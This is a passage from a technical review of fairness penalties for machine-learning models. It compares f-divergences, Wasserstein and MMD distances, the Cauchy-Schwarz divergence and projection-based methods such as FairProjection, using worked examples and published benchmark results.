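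Tuning may explain part of chi-squared's lead. Zhong and Tandon list one range of weights per dataset, not one per divergence. At their top weight for the tabular data, approval rates of 0.50 and 0.40 give a penalty of 0.375 with chi-squared, 0.184 with KL and 0.091 with squared Hellinger. If all three used the same range, the penalties for KL and squared Hellinger may have been too weak to reach the smallest gaps. Baharlouei and colleagues used separate ranges, which removes the advantage chi-squared gets from a shared range. But their range for chi-squared was twice as long as the one for KL, although the divergences' scales suggest it should be half as long.

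Another possible explanation is the choice of distributions to compare. f-FERM compares each group with the whole population, which keeps the divergences nearly proportional to each other. With two equal groups and rates of 0.50 and 0.10, chi-squared is 1.9 times KL, close to the factor of 2 at parity. Two penalties in constant proportion give the same curve once the developer adjusts λ, so f-FERM's finding for two groups is expected. Zhong and Tandon compare the groups with each other. Chi-squared is then 2.8 times KL at the same rates (summing each divergence over both orders), so it grows faster than KL as the gap widens.

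Their results fit this pattern. Chi-squared alone ranked first on Law School and CelebA, where the starting gaps were both 0.44, and it shared first place on Adult and COMPAS, where they were 0.09 and 0.13. But a wide starting gap also gives the low-bias range more weight in the whole-curve area, which makes any difference between divergences easier to see.

The estimator can matter more than the divergence. On Law School, switching from the neural to the plug-in estimator raised chi-squared's area by 0.02, while changing the divergence under either estimator changed the area by at most 0.01. In f-FERM, the auxiliary variables A serve as the estimator, and Baharlouei and colleagues used the same step size for A in all experiments. Near parity, A approaches its best value twice as fast for KL as for chi-squared, because the curvature of f* is 1 for KL and ½ for chi-squared. This could have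 helped KL with small groups and small batches. But speed alone doesn't explain KL's improvement, because the curvature is 2 for Jensen-Shannon and for f-FERM's version of squared Hellinger, and neither improved as KL did.

None of these papers ran an experiment that could separate these explanations. Such an experiment would train models with every divergence, using both kinds of comparison and the same estimator, search a suitable range of weights for each, and repeat the runs with many seeds.

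### Eight groups and three hair colours

Monnier and colleagues tested MIFair, which penalises the mutual information between predictions and groups, on more complicated cases. On Adult, they formed eight groups from race, sex and whether the person lived in a family. On CelebA, they formed four groups from sex and the label "chubby", and trained one model to recognise smiles and another to distinguish blond, brown and black hair. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

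On Adult, a penalty weight of about 0.16 brought all groups' rates of positive decisions within 0.2 of each other. Equal opportunity needed a weight of about 13 and worked less well for non-white groups, since only a quarter of people in the data have the positive label. A tolerance of 0.2 is generous on this dataset, because a model that reproduced the 0.19 gap between men's and women's high-income rates in Kamishima and colleagues' census records would meet it. For hair colour, the strongest weight reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. This is evidence that the penalty works with more than two outcomes, which neither Zhong and Tandon nor Baharlouei and colleagues tested.

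Monnier and colleagues compared their method with one other, the kernel density penalty, on the Adult dataset with 20 groups. The total deviation below is the sum of the differences between each group's positive rate and the overall rate.

| Share of the maximum weight | MIFair accuracy | MIFair total deviation | Kernel density accuracy | Kernel density total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 1.10 | 0.846 | 1.10 |
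| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.021 |
| 0.75 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.191 | 0.602 | 0.081 |

They point out that MIFair is much more accurate. But the two methods aren't equally fair at the same share of the maximum weight, and the last two kernel density models are worse than predicting a low income for everybody, which would give an accuracy of about 0.75 and no deviation. It is more useful to compare MIFair with a random mixture of the kernel density model in the second row and the model without a penalty. When the mixture's total deviation is 0.191, its accuracy is about 0.774. MIFair reaches 0.788 at the same deviation, which is a modest advantage.

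At least one mutual-information value in the original table looks like a misprint. The table lists 0.32 for the kernel density model whose total deviation is 0.021, but decisions that differ so little between groups can't have a mutual information above about 0.05.

The results also depend heavily on which distributions the penalty compares. Monnier and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to be equally accurate for all eight groups. It succeeded, but the gaps in positive rates barely narrowed, and the gaps in equal opportunity sometimes widened. Changing f would not have prevented this, because groups with equal accuracy can have very different rates of positive decisions.

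### Old data and narrow questions

Adult comes from the 1994 US census, according to *You Only Debias Once* (2025), so its $50,000 threshold is in 1994 dollars. The Law School records come from a study published in 1998. Researchers still use these datasets. *FairSHAP* (2025) used Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and two other tables, one also from the 1990s census, and Monnier and colleagues used Adult and CelebA in 2026. Reusing the same datasets makes results easier to compare, but methods can become tuned to the datasets' quirks.

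Some of the tasks are also far from any real decision. One is predicting whether a celebrity's face looks attractive, which nobody uses to allocate loans or jobs. The label is an opinion, so equalized odds treats the labellers' taste as the truth. In the Law School data, 89% of the 21,791 students have the positive label. Zhong and Tandon kept only 22% of the records, to get equal numbers with each label. The starting gap of 0.44 was therefore measured on an artificial population in which half the students fail, and a model with that gap might behave quite differently on a real class.

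The test sets are also small. The one for COMPAS has 2,165 people, so an accuracy near 0.68 has a standard error of 0.01, about as large as many of the differences between methods. If Zhong and Tandon used the same split of the data in all five runs, their standard deviations don't include this error. But the methods shared a test set, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual scores.

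Adult can also distort the measures of unfairness. *FairSplit* (2026) compares the groups' scores at every threshold, using both the average gap and the largest gap. Scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, so small changes between seeds can make the largest gap wide while the average gap stays small. The studies of f-divergences measured fairness only on final decisions, so they do not show whether the penalties equalise scores, which is where an f-divergence can improve most on the parity gap.

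The accuracy lost to parity also depends on the dataset. *FairSplit* cites a proof that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels, minus the parity gap. If that difference is 0.19, as between men and women in Kamishima and colleagues' records, the error rates must add up to at least 0.19 under exact parity. A method's loss of accuracy on Adult is therefore a poor guide to its loss on data where the groups have similar outcomes.

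Newer collections of tasks would allow broader tests. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models on 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. It compares them only with models that have no fairness penalty and one other fairness method, so it doesn't show how f-divergence penalties would perform on those tasks. Among the f-divergence studies, only Baharlouei and colleagues used newer census data, and only to test models across the 50 states.

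## What are the alternatives to an f-divergence between groups?

An f-divergence between two groups' scores does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.50 and everyone in group B scores 0.51. No score occurs in both groups, so total variation (TV) is 1, its maximum, and KL is infinite. Both values would be the same if everyone in group B scored 0.90. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. It is 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

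The problem also affects training. Moving group B from 0.90 to 0.51 brings the groups much closer but leaves TV at 1, so a TV penalty does not favor that move.

### Does the distance between scores matter?

The Wasserstein distance depends on distances between outcomes, which mean nothing when the outcomes have no natural order. Even with ordered scores, it can be small when one group is completely excluded. If everyone in group A scores 0.50 and everyone in group B scores 0.51, a lender with a threshold of 0.505 approves everyone in group B and nobody in group A. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, because it equals the parity gap averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, and the gap is 1 between 0.50 and 0.51 and zero elsewhere. That value describes the disparity well if the lender sets interest rates directly from the scores, but it guarantees almost nothing about approval rates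 if the lender uses a single threshold.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the scores, whereas an f-divergence is the same on the probability and log-odds scales. On the probability scale, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 are about as far apart as scores of 0.001 and 0.010. On the log-odds scale, the second pair is 58 times as far apart as the first.

The contrast is weaker in practice because few methods compare exact scores. f-FERM compares average scores, which gives a TV of 0.01 in this example. Replacing each score with a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1 gives a TV of 0.04 and a KL of 0.005. For yes/no decisions coded as 1 and 0, the Wasserstein distance and TV both equal the parity gap.

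### Integral probability metrics

The Wasserstein distance belongs to a family called integral probability metrics. To define one, a developer chooses a set of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every score. The distance is the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any of these functions produces:

D(P, Q) = max over ψ of |average of ψ under P − average of ψ under Q|.

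| Distance | Test functions | 0.50 against 0.51 | 0.50 against 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | all functions with values between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov | 1 up to some threshold, 0 above it | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | functions with a slope between −1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | smooth functions built from a kernel | 0.10 | 1.41 |

The Kolmogorov distance is the largest parity gap across all thresholds, so it suits a lender who will use one threshold but hasn't chosen it yet. TV also covers rules that treat a middle band of scores differently. In the earlier hiring example, where most of group A goes to interview, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.2 and TV is 0.4.

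MMD uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. The MMD values in the table were computed with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, which counts two scores as similar if they differ by less than about 0.1. MMD levels off at 1.41 once the two groups' scores are several widths apart.

Every integral probability metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so total variation (TV) and its multiples are the only f-divergences that are also integral probability metrics.

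Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, interpret the test functions as utility functions. A person judging a model before birth would not know their group, features or preferences. If the distance is at most ε, their expected utility differs between the groups by at most ε, whichever utility function in the set they have. The Wasserstein distance covers people whose satisfaction changes gradually with the score, such as borrowers whose interest rate depends on it, while the Kolmogorov distance covers people who only care whether they pass a threshold. The paper concludes that there is no objective reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance, which the usual definition of parity for scores uses.

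The interpretation helps a developer choose a distance, but the sets of preferences include some that nobody has. The set for TV, for instance, includes a person who is happy only with a score between 0.40 and 0.45. Limiting TV protects against such cases but reduces accuracy somewhat, which makes sense only if a later rule could single out scores in that range.

All the distances in the table are zero exactly when the groups' distributions match, so none of them avoids the objections to parity itself. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts job candidates' skill from their grades and age group. Grades match skill perfectly for younger candidates and are unrelated to it for older ones. The most accurate model uses the younger candidates' grades and gives every older candidate the same middling prediction. The most accurate model that satisfies exact parity must spread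 out the older candidates' predictions too. It does so by their grades, so their salaries end up unrelated to their skill.

### Removing the bias of small batches

Rychener and colleagues prove that the plain mini-batch estimate of any integral probability metric is too high on average, as it is for f-divergences. For the square of MMD, however, there is a simple correction. The squared MMD is

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

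The plain estimate is biased because it pairs each person with everyone in their group, including themselves. With the simplest kernel, the product of two predictions, the squared MMD is the squared gap in averages. If a batch contains eight men and eight women, and the true approval rate is 0.5 for both, the product of two different men's decisions averages 0.25, but a man's decision multiplied by itself averages 0.5. Eight of the 64 pairs of men are self-pairs, so the average over all pairs is 0.281 instead of 0.25. The women add the same excess of 0.031, which gives the bias of 0.0625 that the squared gap had earlier. Leaving out the self-pairs makes the estimate correct on average, though it can be negative in a single batch.

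The correction needs at least two people from each group in every batch. When the data arrive as a stream, Rychener and colleagues extend a batch until it meets this requirement. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, this takes 200 people on average. Extending batches over-represents the small group, so the prediction loss counts its two members in an extended batch as one person.

One alternative is the energy distance, a squared MMD that equals twice the average squared parity gap across all thresholds. Unlike f-FERM, it applies directly to continuous predictions and needs no auxiliary variables. But it requires comparing every pair of people in a batch, so its memory use grows with the square of the batch size.

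On a dataset about drug use, a network trained without a penalty was at least 80% accurate and had a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.20. The results depended heavily on the batch size with the plain estimate but hardly changed with the corrected estimate, which consistently produced accurate and fair models. In a regression test with batches of four, the model trained with the plain estimate stopped improving after about 500 training examples.

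Rychener and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against Kolmogorov distance, where a larger area is better. They compared their method with a penalty based on the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance.

| Dataset | Area, energy distance | Area, Sinkhorn | Time, energy distance | Time, Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.823 | 0.825 | 7 s | 416 s |
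| Communities and Crime | 0.829 | 0.829 | 8 s | 217 s |
| COMPAS | 0.661 | 0.666 | 10 s | 2,299 s |

The energy distance gives almost the same trade-offs as Sinkhorn, so its main advantage is speed. The other neural-network method tested did much worse on Adult, with an area of 0.769 against 0.842, though it trained slightly faster there. These comparisons don't show that the energy distance outperforms f-FERM or another f-divergence penalty with unbiased gradients.

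### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence belongs to neither family. Its formula is

D_CS(P, Q) = −ln[(Σ P·Q)² / (Σ P² · Σ Q²)].

For the lender with approval rates of 0.50 and 0.40, the three sums are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, so the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is −ln(0.25/0.26), or 0.039. For rates of 0.11 and 0.01, it falls to 0.013, while KL rises about eightfold and chi-squared about 24-fold. A developer who wants a smooth penalty that is stricter about very low approval rates would therefore get one that is more lenient there.

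In training, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* estimates the divergence from the same three average similarities as MMD, but combines their logarithms:

ln(within A) + ln(within B) − 2 ln(between A and B).

With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, this measure gives 0.01 for scores of 0.50 and 0.51 and 16 for scores of 0.50 and 0.90. Unlike MMD, it keeps growing with distance, so minimizing it still pulls groups together when they are far apart. But because it uses logarithms, leaving out self-pairs doesn't remove the bias of small batches, as it does for MMD. The paper keeps the self-pairs, and its batches on COMPAS had 32 people, only about six of them from the smaller gender group.

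The paper's main theoretical claim is that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is a tighter bound than KL. Its theorem states that for two normal distributions the divergence is never greater than KL in either direction. But the proof uses half of the divergence that the paper defines and estimates, and the theorem is false for the full divergence. Suppose one group's scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other's have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is then 20.2, while KL from the first group to the second is 12.8. If the standard deviations are equal, the two divergences are equal. The inequality also fails for the lender's decisions, which are not normally distributed. Their Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 0.039, about twice the KL of 0.020.

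Even a correct version of the claim that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is smaller than KL would not make it a better fairness penalty, because a larger penalty weight λ can offset the difference in scale. The smaller divergence would also give a weaker guarantee, since a limit on KL would limit the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence but not the reverse. A developer needs a bound on the parity gap, which the paper doesn't prove.

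With many outcomes, no such bound exists for the divergence as defined. Suppose scores are whole percentages and half of each group scores exactly 50. The rest of group A is spread evenly from 51 to 100, and the rest of group B from 0 to 49. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 0.040, almost the same as the lender's. But a threshold just above 50 approves half of group A and nobody in group B, and the divergence between the groups' decisions is 0.69. Applying the threshold has increased the divergence, which cannot happen with an f-divergence. The kernel reduces this problem by smoothing the scores. With a width of 0.1 (10 points), the estimate for this example is about 0.45.

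The experimental results are stronger than the theory. The table gives averages over ten random splits of Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute and both gaps in percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Gap in average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD between internal representations | 81.9% | 2.5 | 17.5 |
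| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| KL between groups | not given | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

KL did about as well as Cauchy-Schwarz on the parity gap, since the difference of 0.4 is less than half of either standard deviation. KL did much worse on equal opportunity. Combining the two penalties at equal weight gave an equal-opportunity gap of 13.4, worse than either alone. The paper tests KL only on this dataset and omits its accuracy, so the results don't show which of the two has the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

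In tests on Adult, COMPAS and a newer census income dataset, with either gender or race as the sensitive attribute, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest equal-opportunity gap in all six cases. Mutual information had the smallest demographic parity gap in four of the six. A developer who only wants demographic parity therefore has little reason to replace mutual information, except that it usually reduced accuracy more.

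The small equal-opportunity gap on Adult reflects only how the model treats people with high incomes. Far more men than women in the census records have high incomes, so a useful model can have both this gap and the demographic-parity gap near zero only if it wrongly predicts a high income for a larger share of low-income women than of low-income men. Equalized odds would count that difference as unfair.

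*Fairness via Independence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, describes the trade-off as smooth and stable across settings, but its results on Adult include an exception. In one series, raising the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.05 reduced the parity gap from 7.2 to 2.8 points, but doubling the weight to 0.1 raised the gap to 7.9. Accuracy fell to 80.0%, from 84.3% at the smallest weight. Exact minimization would not produce this result, so the model probably trained badly at that weight.

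### Distance to the nearest fair model

An f-divergence can also compare a model with another model instead of one group with another. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way in a method called FairProjection, which takes a trained model and finds the closest model that meets a fairness limit. The closest model is the one with the smallest average f-divergence, over all people, between the new and old probabilities of each person's possible outcomes.

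The fairness limit is a separate condition. For demographic parity, each group's average probability of each outcome must be within a fraction α of the overall average. With α = 1/9, no group's average can be less than 80% of another's, which is the four-fifths rule applied to average scores. If the lender's two groups are the same size, their averages of 0.50 and 0.40 are exactly at this limit.

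Here, f determines how the scores change but doesn't set how much unfairness remains. The solution multiplies each old probability by a factor. With KL divergence, a yes/no outcome and known group membership, it multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number. If all the men score 0.50 and all the women 0.40, exact parity multiplies the men's odds by 0.816 and the women's by 1.225, so everyone scores 0.449. When scores vary within a group, their order stays the same.

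Multiplying a group's odds and then applying a threshold of one half is equivalent to giving that group its own threshold, as the most accurate fair classifier also does. But FairProjection equalises average scores, so approval rates can still differ between groups. In the earlier example, the men's chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the women's from 0 to 0.8. The lender originally approves 50% of men and 37.5% of women. With exact parity in average scores, it approves 43.0% of men and 46.3% of women.

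FairProjection solves a convex problem instead of retraining the model. The problem has two multipliers for each combination of group and outcome, so five groups and five outcomes need 50. Alghamdi and colleagues tested it on about 1.4 million records from Brazil's national high school exam. It took 11 minutes, including training the original model, while a method that retrains repeatedly took 224 minutes. Those two methods had the best overall trade-offs between fairness and accuracy on four datasets. On US high school records, FairProjection reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.17 to 0.04 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With five exam grades as outcomes, it also narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy, but the original model was only 34% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

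*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) penalizes a model during training for its distance from the nearest fair model. At each step, the fair models are those in which every group's rate equals the current model's overall rate. Fixing the rate makes the fairness conditions linear, even for criteria that are otherwise hard to handle, such as predictive parity. In lending, predictive parity requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group. An f-divergence between the groups' predictions can't enforce this because it doesn't compare repayment among approved applicants. The rate is reset as the model learns, and Buyl and colleagues have no proof that training converges, though they report that it works well in practice.

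The distance to a fair model measures how much the predictions must change to become fair, while a divergence between groups measures how much the groups' predictions differ. Suppose again that all the men score 0.50 and all the women 0.40. With KL and a common rate of 0.45, the distance to the nearest fair model is 0.0051, about the same as the mutual information between prediction and group. If instead half of the men and 40% of the women score 0.99 and everyone else scores 0.01, the average scores are still about 0.50 and 0.40, so a penalty on averages hardly changes. But the distance to the nearest fair model is 0.072, about 14 times as large, because parity now requires overriding confident predictions. A penalty on this distance penalizes a disparity more when the model is confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

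FairProjection suits a lender who bought a model and can't retrain it, or who wants to try several limits without training a new model for each. It depends on an accurate original model, and Alghamdi and colleagues warn that it may perform worse as the number of groups, labels and constraints grows. It also needs each applicant's group at prediction time, or a second classifier that estimates it. The US ban on employers using separate cut-offs by race or sex also covers adjusting test scores in this way. Buyl and colleagues' training penalty and an f-divergence between groups both avoid this problem because they need the group only during training.
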